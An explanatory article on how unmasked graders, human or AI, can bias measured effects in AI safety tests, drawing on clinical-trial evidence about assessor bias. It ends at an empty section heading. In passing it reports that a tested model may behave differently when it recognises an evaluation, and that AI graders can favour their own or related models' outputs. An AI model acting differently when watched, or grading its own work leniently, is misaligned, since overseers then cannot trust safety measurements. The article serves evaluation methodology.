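# Unmasked graders and bias in measured AI safety effects

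## How a grader's knowledge can change a measured safety effect

In AI safety testing, a grader is a person or an AI model that scores a model's responses or actions. A grader is masked if it does not know which model, or which version of a model, it is scoring, and unmasked if it knows or can tell. Medical researchers more often say "blinded" and "unblinded". The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance for people who write trial protocols, uses "blinding" but acknowledges that others prefer "masking" because blindness is also an eye condition. Safety tests often compare a new model with an old one, or the same model with and without a safeguard. A grader that knows which is which can change the result even when the responses stay the same.

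Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding a set of safety principles to a chatbot's instructions makes its responses safer. The developer sends the same 1,000 risky requests to the chatbot with the principles (the treated arm) and without them (the control arm). An AI grader then marks each of the 2,000 responses safe or unsafe. It marks 22% of the control responses and 15.5% of the treated responses unsafe, so the measured safety effect is 6.5 percentage points. But the developer's script also gave the grader the name of the arm with each response. The grader may have marked some treated responses safe that it would have marked unsafe in the control arm, and the two percentages don't show how many.

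### What an AI grader receives

An AI grader is a language model with written instructions for scoring. It is also called an autograder, a judge or, when it watches an agent's actions, a monitor. According to *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), human grading is expensive and slow, and researchers turned to models as the number of evaluations grew. Some tests don't need an AI grader because a program can check a sum or run code, but deciding whether a response reveals too much about a poison takes reading and judgement.

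UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes how Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, uses a template to combine the question, the answer, a criterion for that question and general grading instructions into a grading request. Tests of refusal, toxicity or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often have no correct answer to use as the criterion, so the evaluator writes the rule into the template instead. The evaluator can also include the whole conversation and any metadata stored with the test item. Either addition can reveal which arm the answer came from. For example, if the safety principles are in the chatbot's standing instructions and the conversation history includes those instructions, the grader's input contains the intervention. If the evaluator doesn't name a grader, Inspect defaults to the model under test, which then scores its own answers.

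Petri, a toolbox of alignment tests that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, leaves still more to the grader. An "auditor" model simulates a scenario for the model under test, and a separate "judge" model scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Each conversation is generated during the test, so the judge has no answer key. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes more than 170 starting scenarios. In one, the auditor plays an invented user in a manic episode over many turns, and the judge then scores the whole conversation on dimensions such as unprompted sycophancy.

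Developers base public comparisons on automated scores like these. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model its most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit, ahead of three earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a slight regression on the same kind of audit. Each model is an arm of the comparison, and a small grading bias can create or hide a slight difference between arms.

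The more judgement a score requires, the more a grader's knowledge can affect it. Cochrane, whose handbook guides reviewers of medical trials, regards deaths and automated test results as usually safe from this influence, and X-ray readings as open to it. Marking an open-ended response unsafe is much closer to reading an X-ray. Medical researchers have measured the bias that comes from assessors' knowledge, and *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* notes that it often favours the experimental treatment. AI graders also react to names and style.

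### Four things a grader may know

An evaluator needs to check separately whether a grader had information about the author's name, its own authorship of the work, the experimental arm and the stakes, because it can have any one of these without the others.

A grader can learn who wrote a response from a single sentence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses a grading template that presents two responses and then adds a line such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", with everything else held constant. A model name would cause limited bias in the chatbot study, since both arms come from the same model, but in a comparison of two companies' products, the grader could use the name to identify which arm a response came from.

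A grader may also know, or infer from familiar phrasing, that it wrote the response. This matters when a developer has its newest model grade both its own responses and its predecessor's, because only one arm contains the grader's own work.

A grader can tell which arm a response came from, without being told, from a file label ("treated" or "baseline") or from a response that quotes the safety principles the model received.

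A grader may also know the consequences of a verdict, such as that an unsafe mark may delay a release or send the model back for retraining. This information does not by itself reveal which arm a response came from. If graders have it for every response, they may be stricter or more lenient throughout. If they also know the arm, it could bias the measured effect more, because they then have a reason to treat one arm's failures as more consequential than the other's.

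Masking the grader is separate from hiding the test from the model being tested. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* lists participants, care providers, outcome assessors and data analysts among the groups that a trial can blind. The tested model corresponds to the participant, and the grader to the outcome assessor. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises a situation as an evaluation. The responses themselves then change, and a perfectly masked grader will accurately score behaviour that would not occur in ordinary use.

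### How grading errors enter the measured effect

Let *p* be the true share of unsafe responses in an arm, where "true" means the verdict of some trusted reference, such as experts who apply the rubric with care. The grader's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of truly unsafe responses that it marks unsafe. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of truly safe responses that it marks unsafe. The unsafe marks come from both groups, so:

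observed unsafe rate = *Se* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same relation for graders that mark answers correct or incorrect in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that an imperfect grader overstates how often a rare outcome occurs and understates how often a common one does. With *Se* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, the grader overstates unsafe rates below one third, because false alarms outnumber misses, and understates higher ones.

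A comparison can survive this. If the grader has the same *Se* and *f* in both arms, the false alarms largely cancel on subtraction, and what remains is:

measured effect = (*Se* − *f*) · (*p*<sub>control</sub> − *p*<sub>treated</sub>)

In this example, the true unsafe rates are 20% in the control arm and 15% in the treated arm. In both arms, the grader marks 90% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe outputs as unsafe. It therefore reports 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22% for control and 0.90 × 15% + 0.05 × 85% = 17.75% for treated. The measured effect is 4.25 points, or 0.85 times the true effect of 5 points. This estimate has the right sign and is conservative.

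Cochrane calls measurement errors like these non-differential, meaning unrelated to which treatment a participant received. Differential errors differ systematically between the arms, and Cochrane considers them less likely when assessors are blinded. In the chatbot study, suppose the arm label leads the grader to excuse some unsafe responses from the treated chatbot, so that *Se* falls to 0.75 there and stays at 0.90 for control. The treated arm's observed rate becomes 0.75 × 15% + 0.05 × 85% = 15.5%, and the measured effect rises to 6.5 points, which are the figures in the developer's report. The true benefit was 5 points. A grader with the same error rates in both arms would have measured 4.25 points, so the label added 2.25.

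Written out with separate error rates for each arm, the measured effect has three parts:

(*Se*<sub>control</sub> − *f*<sub>control</sub>) · (*p*<sub>control</sub> − *p*<sub>treated</sub>) + (*Se*<sub>control</sub> − *Se*<sub>treated</sub>) · *p*<sub>treated</sub> + (*f*<sub>control</sub> − *f*<sub>treated</sub>) · (1 − *p*<sub>treated</sub>)

Only the first part depends on the intervention's true effect. The other two are differential grading error, and they remain even when the intervention does nothing. If 20% of responses are unsafe in both arms, the grader that is lenient towards treated responses reports 22% unsafe for control and 0.75 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 19% for treated, so an intervention with no effect appears to reduce unsafe responses by 3 percentage points.

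| Grader's error rates | Control, observed | Treated, observed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *True rates 20% and 15% (true effect 5 points)* | | | |
| *Se* 0.90, *f* 0.05 in both arms | 22% | 17.75% | 4.25 points |
| *Se* 0.75 in both arms | 19% | 15.5% | 3.5 points |
| *Se* 0.75 for treated only | 22% | 15.5% | 6.5 points |
| *f* 0.10 for treated only | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| *f* 0.15 for treated only | 22% | 26.25% | −4.25 points |
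| *True rates 20% and 20% (no true effect)* | | | |
| *Se* 0.75 for treated only | 22% | 19% | 3 points |

Grading both arms leniently hides part of the benefit, while applying the same leniency only to the treated arm exaggerates it. The lower rows for the 5-point effect show a grader that is stricter with the treated arm, perhaps because a mention of safety principles prompts a closer search for violations. Five extra false alarms per hundred safe responses in that arm eliminate the measured effect, and ten make a helpful intervention look harmful.

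False alarms affect the result this much because most responses are safe. With 15% of treated responses unsafe, a one-point change in the treated arm's false-positive rate (*f*) moves the measured effect by 0.85 points, while a one-point change in its sensitivity (*Se*) moves it by 0.15. The imbalance grows as models get safer. If 2% of responses are truly unsafe in each arm and a grader's false-positive rate is 5% for control and 4% for treated, the measured benefit will be almost one point, about half of what a perfect intervention could achieve. For well-behaved models, small shifts in how strictly graders judge harmless answers are therefore a greater danger than excusing serious failures.

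Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives an equivalent formula for companies that use AI graders to decide on product changes. His grader has the same accuracy as the one above, but it identifies good answers rather than unsafe ones. If it becomes three points less likely to recognise a good answer from the changed product, a true improvement of 2 points appears as a decline of 0.25. Schultzberg also gives a limit on the added distortion, which can never exceed the larger of the two gaps in accuracy between the arms. An evaluator who could show that both gaps were under one point could trust the sign of an effect well above one point.

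A larger sample will not reveal the bias and can make it look like a real effect. With 500 responses per arm, the spurious 3-point benefit in the table is within the range expected from chance. With 5,000 per arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, which looks like solid evidence for an intervention that does nothing.

Differences in grader accuracy of this size and larger do occur. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI graders mark two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind with one grader and 11.5 points behind with another. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. For the first grader, the factor that corresponds to *Se* − *f* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The second grader, Gemma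 4, underrated an earlier model from its own family, so it isn't safe to assume the direction of such errors in advance. The task tested factual accuracy rather than safety, and the graders were poor, but the same arithmetic applies to safety grades.

The usual check on a grader, its overall agreement with reference labels, can miss all of this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined an automatic scorer that looked for invented facts in answers about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. The arms were six ways of prompting the model, some neutral and some insistent. Over 288 responses, the scorer achieved an F1 of 0.916, a good score on a standard 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one arm to 33.3% in another. Crayton notes that with 48 responses per arm, this spread could be chance. Firmer evidence comes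 from 300 matched cases, in which a more insistent prompt raised invented claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer but by 2.3 according to the reference labels. Those labels came from another AI model, so the 7-point gap shows disagreement between two graders and not necessarily an error by the scorer.

Grader error can also differ between companies. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and found that organisations use different judges, protocols and reporting conventions. Two published safety scores may therefore come from graders with different *Se* and *f*, so part of the difference between the scores would be due to the graders, even if both were fully masked.

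Error can also be unequal within a single study for reasons other than the grader knowing the arm. Crayton's scorer applied fixed rules to clear cases and sent ambiguous responses to a language model, and changing the prompt can change how many responses are ambiguous. A safety intervention could do the same by making a chatbot hedge more or refuse in part. Masking would remove the error that comes from knowing the arm, but treated responses could still be harder to score.

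## Trials in which masked and unmasked assessors judged the same patients

In some clinical trials, two people judge the same outcome in the same patients, and only one of them knows which treatment each patient received. This is the most direct way to measure how an assessor's knowledge changes a result, because differences in patients, treatments or outcome definitions can't explain why a treatment looks better to one assessor than to the other. Comparing masked trials with separate, unmasked trials is less reliable, because the masked trials may also be larger or better run. MetaBLIND, a study that compared separate trials, found no average difference between masked and unmasked ones.

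### The ratio of odds ratios

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed trials that used both masked and unmasked assessors for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. It measured the bias in each trial with the ratio of odds ratios (ROR).

The odds of a bad outcome are the share of patients who have it divided by the share who don't. An odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the control group's, so a value below 1 indicates a benefit. The ROR compares the odds ratios from the two assessors:

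ROR = odds ratio from unmasked assessors ÷ odds ratio from masked assessors

An ROR below 1 means that the unmasked assessors made the treatment look better than the masked assessors did.

In the chatbot example, the AI grader marked 15.5% of treated and 22% of control responses unsafe when it saw the arm labels, and would have marked 17.75% and 22% without them. The calculation is:

unmasked odds ratio = (15.5 / 84.5) ÷ (22 / 78) = 0.650

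masked odds ratio = (17.75 / 82.25) ÷ (22 / 78) = 0.765

ROR = 0.650 ÷ 0.765 = 0.85

The labels lowered the odds ratio by 15%. The ROR compares two sets of grades, and either set may be inaccurate. Here the true unsafe rates of 15% and 20% give an odds ratio of 0.71, between the two graders' odds ratios.

### Results for three kinds of outcome

The same team followed the 2012 review with two more. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) covers scores such as illness severity, and *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) covers how long patients go before an event such as disease progression. In the table, I² is the estimated share of the variation between trials that is not due to chance.

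| Type of outcome | Trials (patients) | Unmasked compared with masked (95% interval) | I² | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (2012) | 21 (4,391) | ROR 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 45% | 36% |
| Measurement scale (2013) | 16 (2,854) | −0.23 standard deviations (−0.40 to −0.06) | 46% | 68% (14% to 230%) |
| Time to event, all trials (2014) | 11 (1,969) | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12) | 44% | – |
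| Time to event, standard comparisons | 7 | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) | – | 27% (7% to 43%) |
| Time to event, oral against intravenous drug | 4 | Ratio of hazard ratios 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82) | – | Reversed |

For binary outcomes, the 36% is the average reduction in the odds ratio (1 − 0.64), not the share of the reported benefit that is false. If masked assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unmasked assessors with the average bias would find 0.51. If masked assessors found no effect and 20% of control patients had a bad outcome, unmasked assessors would report bad outcomes in about 14% of treated patients. The interval for the average exaggeration runs from 4% to 57%. Individual trials varied much more, with RORs from 0.02 to 14.4, and the unmasked assessors were more optimistic in 15 of the 21.

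The 68% for measurement scales is calculated differently, as the bias divided by the benefit that masked assessors found. Masked assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and unmasked assessors added 0.23. The same bias would exaggerate smaller benefits more in relative terms. Hróbjartsson and colleagues note that it would exaggerate a large effect of 0.8 by 29% and a small effect of 0.2 by 115%.

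Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55, a standard conversion, gives an approximate difference in standard deviations. An ROR of 0.64 becomes −0.25, close to the −0.23 from measurement scales. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate sets of trials, because seven of the 16 trials in the 2013 analysis also appear in the 2012 one.

The time-to-event review used hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in the two groups. Its overall average of 0.88 is hard to interpret because it combines biases in opposite directions. Seven trials compared a new treatment with a placebo, no treatment or an active control, and unmasked assessors favoured the new treatment. The other four compared the same drug taken by mouth or by infusion, and unmasked assessors favoured the infusion.

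### How assessors can mostly agree and still be biased

Masked and unmasked assessors usually reached the same verdict. In the 12 trials with data on individual agreement, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that the assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. They also calculated how many unmasked verdicts in each trial would have to change to bring the ROR to 1. The median number was 2.5 patients, and the median share of patients assessed was 3%.

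An invented trial shows how so few patients can matter. Each arm has 100 patients, and the masked assessor finds 30 treatment failures in each, so the treatment has no measured effect. The unmasked assessor disagrees about 44 of the 200 patients, which gives the same 78% agreement.

Twenty of the disagreements are in the control arm, where the unmasked assessor records ten failures as successes and ten successes as failures, so the total stays at 30 failures. In the treated arm, the assessor records 15 failures as successes and nine successes as failures, which reduces the total to 24. The unmasked odds ratio is (24 / 76) ÷ (30 / 70) = 0.74. The masked odds ratio is 1, so the ROR is also 0.74. A net change of six patients, or 3% of the trial, produces a 26% exaggeration.

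| How the unmasked assessor disagrees | Agreement | Failures, treated | Failures, control | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 patients per arm, equally in both directions | 78% | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 20 control patients equally; 24 treated patients, 15 towards success and nine towards failure | 78% | 24 | 30 | 0.74 |
| Six treated patients, all towards success | 97% | 24 | 30 | 0.74 |

Bias depends on whether the disagreements lean one way in one arm, so the same level of agreement can occur with no bias or substantial bias, and raising agreement from 78% to 97% need not reduce the bias at all. An AI grader that matches expert labels on 97% of responses could have an ROR of 0.74 if all its errors were failures in the treated arm that it marked as passes. The ROR is even more sensitive when failures are rare. If the masked assessor had found only 15 failures per arm, removing six from the treated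 arm would have given an ROR of 0.56.

In the real trials, unmasked assessors were more lenient than masked assessors towards both groups, especially the treated one. Among control patients, they recorded 563 failures where masked assessors recorded 686, or 18% fewer. Among treated patients, they recorded 421 instead of 649, or 35% fewer. These totals give a ratio of relative risks of 0.79, almost identical to the 0.78 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained by formally pooling the trials. In terms of the misclassification formula, sensitivity appears to have fallen in both arms but further in the treated arm, which biased the comparison.

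Assessors' errors distort a trial's result far less when they favour neither arm. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, describe simulations in which assessors misclassified patients. When the errors favoured one arm, misclassifying roughly 2% to 6% of participants was enough to change a trial's result. When the errors were unrelated to treatment, the result of a simulated 5,000-patient trial held until assessors had misclassified about 65% of the events.

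Unmasked assessors can be biased even when they use a reliable scale. The largest bias in the 2013 review came from a trial of two fillers for facial wrinkles. Three masked investigators scored photographs and found a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations for the new filler, while the unmasked investigators who gave the treatment inspected patients in person and found 1.57. An earlier validation study had reported an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for the scale, which means that different observers usually gave similar scores. Assessors with the same expectation can agree closely and share the same bias, so, as Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out, training unmasked assessors to agree with one another is no substitute for masking them.

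### A multiple sclerosis trial with two neurologists per patient

The best-known of these trials tested two treatments for multiple sclerosis in Canada. One group received intravenous cyclophosphamide, which suppresses the immune system, and the steroid prednisone. A second group took both drugs and had weekly plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood. The placebo group received inactive medication and sham plasma exchange.

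*The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001; first published in 1994) compared the scores of masked and unmasked neurologists in a trial where one of each examined every patient at every assessment. The masked neurologists' scores showed no benefit over placebo from either plasma exchange or intravenous cyclophosphamide. The unmasked neurologists' scores showed a statistically significant benefit from plasma exchange at 6, 12 and 24 months, but none from cyclophosphamide. The investigators had chosen the masked scores for their primary analysis, and Noseworthy and colleagues concluded that masking had prevented a false positive.

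They also checked whether patients' knowledge of their treatment could have played a part. In the plasma-exchange and placebo groups, patients who correctly guessed their treatment had much the same course of disease as those who did not. This doesn't suggest that patients' knowledge influenced how they behaved in front of the neurologists, though it doesn't rule that out.

The trial illustrates assessor bias clearly but is rather weak statistical evidence for it, so the case for that bias depends on the pooled trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues note that the effect was inconsistent across time points and appeared for only one of the two treatments. They combined both treated groups and counted the patients whose disability had worsened by at least one point on a ten-point scale after 12 months. The ROR was 0.81, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.61, and changing the verdicts on two of 140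 patients would have brought it to 1. A small difference can also move a result across the significance threshold, so a significant result from one neurologist and a non-significant result from another do not prove that the two differ by more than chance.

### When the bias ran against the new treatment

*Oral ganciclovir as maintenance treatment for cytomegalovirus retinitis in patients with AIDS* (1995) compared a new oral form of ganciclovir with the intravenous form in patients with a sight-threatening eye infection. A masked grader read photographs of the retina and found that the infection took an average of 57 days to progress on the oral drug and 62 days on the intravenous drug, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ophthalmologists who knew the treatment examined the patients' eyes directly and reported 68 and 96 days, a significant advantage for the intravenous drug. The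 relative risk of progression on the oral drug was 1.08 based on the photographs and 1.68 based on the ophthalmologists' examinations.

The ophthalmologists detected progression later than the photographic grader in both groups, by 11 days with the oral drug and 34 days with the infusion. Photographs may reveal damage sooner than direct examination, which could explain a delay in both groups but doesn't easily explain why the delay was about three times as long with the infusion.

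Doctors had some reason to expect less from the oral drug, since the infusion was the established treatment and less than a tenth of an oral dose of ganciclovir reaches the bloodstream. If the ophthalmologists shared that doubt, they may have looked harder for progression in patients on the oral drug or been slower to record it in patients on the infusion. Such a bias favours the treatment the assessor expects to work better, whether or not it is the new one. The 2012 review included a similar retinitis trial with an extreme ROR in the same unusual direction. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues reversed its direction, on the view that its assessors had favoured the treatment they trusted, the pooled ROR moved from 0.64 to 0.57.

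Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that a conscientious assessor who worries about favouring the new treatment can also overcorrect and favour the control.

The evidence that assessors' expectations explain the bias is indirect, because the reviews did not measure what each assessor believed. The closest substitute was a score for how involved the unmasked assessor was in the trial, which was meant to reflect a personal preference for a favourable result. This score did not predict the size of the bias for binary outcomes (P = 0.60) or measurement scales (P = 0.64), but with so few trials, the reviews could have detected only a strong relationship.

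The averages probably combine trials with neutral assessors and trials whose assessors had strong expectations, so the bias is likely to be larger than average when assessors have strong expectations. Hróbjartsson and colleagues say nobody can safely predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a single trial, and advise against using 0.64 as a correction factor.

### Limits of the evidence

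The reviews cover few trials, and nearly all the outcomes required judgement. Bias appeared larger where more judgement was needed. Binary outcomes that the reviewers rated clearly subjective had a pooled ROR of 0.55, compared with 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. For measurement scales, the corresponding differences were −0.29 and −0.04 standard deviations. Neither trend was statistically significant. No trial in either analysis had a fully objective outcome, so the results provide little evidence about outcomes that need no judgement.

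In many trials, the unmasked assessor was the clinician who had treated the patient, and the masked assessor was a specialist looking at a photograph or X-ray. Their verdicts could therefore differ because of training or method, without any bias from knowing the treatment, and these differences need not affect both arms equally. In the 2013 review, the difference between assessors was −0.09 standard deviations when both used the same type of procedure and −0.30 when they did not. The interval for the same-procedure trials ran from −0.24 to 0.06, so those trials alone don't establish a bias. The results for binary outcomes differ in the same direction, with an ROR of 0.72 for the same type of procedure and 0.61 for different types, although the intervals overlap widely. Differences in professional role are a less likely explanation for the binary results, because the ROR was 0.50 when both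 assessors had the same type of role and 0.72 when they didn't, again with wide intervals.

Investigators may also have chosen to use or report two assessors for reasons connected with the result. Of the 25 trials that qualified for the 2012 review, only six had published usable results from both kinds of assessor. Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained results for another 15 from trial authors and a regulator's website, and had to leave the remaining four out of the main analysis. The four trials whose publications focused on observer bias showed less bias on average (0.84) than the other 17 (0.59), which suggests that investigators don't publish such comparisons mainly when they find a striking bias. However, the trials are too few to settle the matter.

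Later and larger comparisons have found much less bias. Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, compared assessments by local investigators, who knew the treatment, with those by central reviewers. In 92 reports on how long patients lived without their cancer progressing, the ratio of hazard ratios was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98), meaning that local investigators exaggerated the treatment effect by about 5%. In 74 reports on whether tumours responded to treatment, the ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09). Cancer investigators generally apply standard criteria to scans, so their expectations have less room to influence the result than when assessors rate their overall impression of a patient.

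Selective reporting may have made these estimates too reassuring. Only 92 of the 149 reports that used both kinds of reviewer for progression gave results from both, and only 74 of 136 did so for tumour response. Funada and colleagues could not confirm that the central reviewers were masked in 42 of the 114 reports they analysed. If some of those reviewers knew which treatment patients received, the comparison would tend to understate the effect of masking.

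Godolphin and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 47 trials in which both local investigators and a central committee assessed subjective binary outcomes. On average, the two sets of assessments gave the same estimated treatment effect (ratio of odds ratios 1.00, 0.97 to 1.04). But the review tested the value of a central committee, and many of its comparisons were between two masked assessors because some local investigators were also masked. There was weak evidence that the result depended on whether the local investigators knew the treatment (P = 0.07).

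The material a masked committee receives can also bias its judgments. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a masked committee that decides whether an adverse event occurred by reading an unmasked researcher's description. If the researcher plays down events in the treated group, the committee may also underrate them, even without knowing who received the treatment. The researcher's and committee's assessments then agree because they share a bias, and the ROR stays close to 1.

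## Comparisons between masked and unmasked trials

Few trials have two sets of assessors, so the same-patient reviews cover only a few dozen trials. Researchers can include thousands more by comparing trials that masked their assessors with trials that didn't. Several large studies of this kind found that unmasked trials exaggerate benefits, but a study that took particular care to separate the effect of masking assessors from that of masking patients and care providers found no average difference.

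### How researchers compare trials

Meta-epidemiology is the study of how trials' methods affect their results. A researcher collects many meta-analyses, each of which combines masked and unmasked trials of much the same question, such as whether a drug prevents relapse. The researcher then calculates a ratio of odds ratios (ROR) for each meta-analysis, as in the same-patient reviews but from separate unmasked and masked trials, and averages the RORs.

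Comparing trials only within a meta-analysis keeps the treatment and the illness roughly constant. Otherwise, a researcher might compare unmasked trials of surgery with masked trials of drugs and mistake a difference between treatments for an effect of masking. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, reviewed 24 studies and excluded any that did not compare trials within meta-analyses.

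A simple average doesn't show whether the bias is similar everywhere. A Bayesian hierarchical model estimates that as well. Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*, used one in a project called BRANDO. For trial *i* in meta-analysis *m*, the model is:

log odds ratio = δ<sub>im</sub> + β<sub>im</sub> · X<sub>im</sub>

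β<sub>im</sub> ~ Normal(b<sub>m</sub>, κ²), and b<sub>m</sub> ~ Normal(b<sub>0</sub>, φ²)

X is 1 for an unmasked trial and 0 for a masked one. δ is the treatment effect, which can vary from trial to trial, and β is the bias that lack of masking adds. The average bias across all meta-analyses is b<sub>0</sub>, and its exponential is the ROR. φ is how much the average bias differs from one meta-analysis to another, and κ is how much the bias differs between trials in the same meta-analysis. An average ROR of 1 would mean that masking rarely matters if κ and φ were near zero, but if either were large, it would mean that masking often matters and that the biases point in opposite directions.

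### MetaBLIND

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), the MetaBLIND study, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues applied this model to 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. The sample came from Cochrane reviews published or updated in 2013 and early 2014. Many earlier studies had compared "double-blind" trials with all others, but that label doesn't show who was masked. The MetaBLIND team coded masking separately for patients, care providers and assessors. Two people read each trial report, and the team wrote to some investigators whose reports were unclear.

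| Who was unmasked | Type of outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Reported by masked assessors | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Care providers | Care providers' decisions, such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Care providers | Reported by masked patients or assessors | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
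| Assessors | All subjective outcomes | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Assessors | Low subjectivity, such as heart rate | 15 (155) | 0.94 (0.71 to 1.21) |
| Assessors | Moderate, such as wound infection | 23 (165) | 1.05 (0.83 to 1.38) |
| Assessors | High, such as depression scores | 8 (77) | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63) |

Every interval includes 1. For assessors, the data are compatible with an average exaggeration of up to 14% and with an average bias of similar size against the treatment. The estimated bias decreased with subjectivity, but the intervals are too wide to establish a trend in either direction.

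The result for assessors stayed between 1.02 and 1.04 when Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted in turn for patient masking, missing data, trial size and allocation concealment (whether recruiters could foresee which treatment the next patient would get), and it was 1.01 after they dropped trials with unclear masking. In nearly the same set of trials, poor allocation concealment had an ROR of 0.88 (0.76 to 1.02), a hint that the method can detect a bias of that size. The finding for assessors surprised the team, which included the lead author of the same-patient reviews, and they advised researchers to keep masking trials until someone had replicated the study.

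Other between-trial evidence on assessors agrees with MetaBLIND. Page and colleagues pooled four earlier studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes and found an ROR of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13). For drug side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports an ROR of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) for unmasked assessors.

### Studies that found exaggeration

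Results from two larger databases suggest the opposite. BRANDO combined seven earlier studies, with 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses, and compared double-blind trials with the rest. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017), known as ROBES, analysed 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses. It used Cochrane reviewers' ratings of masking, which covered patients, staff and assessors together. The RORs below adjust for other flaws in the trials' design.

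| Outcome | BRANDO | ROBES |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.86 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.94) |
| Deaths from any cause | 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) | 0.87 (0.73 to 1.03) |
| Other objective outcomes | 0.91 (0.64 to 1.33) | 0.95 (0.79 to 1.12) |
| Subjective outcomes | 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) |

The BRANDO results look like assessor bias, with clear exaggeration for subjective outcomes and none for deaths. The ROBES results are harder to explain that way because the estimates for deaths and subjective outcomes are almost the same. An assessor's expectations can't change whether a patient has died, so if the ROBES estimate for deaths isn't due to chance, it must come from something other than grading, such as differences in care or weaknesses that the adjustment missed. Part of the estimate for subjective outcomes could have the same source.

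Unmasked trials exaggerate effects more consistently when outcomes are subjective. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of 80 meta-epidemiological studies, found significantly larger effects without double masking in five of 15 analyses of binary outcomes, and in four of five analyses restricted to subjective binary outcomes.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, gathered 47 studies and, unlike BRANDO and ROBES, examined the masking of assessors separately. For binary outcomes, 12 studies gave a pooled ROR of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). Three studies that compared masked and unmasked assessments within the same trials gave a similar ROR of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92).

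Pitre and colleagues had low certainty in the first estimate and moderate certainty in the second. They judged nearly all 47 studies to be at high or probably high risk of bias, mainly because few had adjusted for allocation concealment or published a protocol. The only adjusted estimate for assessors was 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22), from a sample of 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials that matches MetaBLIND's. MetaBLIND's unadjusted estimate was already 1.01, so the adjusted result is not evidence that adjustment removed the bias.

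In dentistry, the difference between masked and unmasked trials depends on who was unmasked. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) compared 540 oral-health trials from 64 meta-analyses, using outcomes on measurement scales. Lack of masking for both patients and assessors was associated with effects 0.19 standard deviations larger (95% CI 0.06 to 0.32), equivalent to an ROR of about 0.71. For assessors alone, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations (−0.06 to 0.18), or an ROR of about 0.90.

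The larger figure can't be attributed to assessors, because patients who know their treatment may behave or describe their symptoms differently. It also comes mostly from comparing trials that reported masking with trials that reported it poorly. Of the 102 trials that failed the combined criterion, Saltaji and colleagues rated 95 as unclear and only seven as definitely inadequate.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

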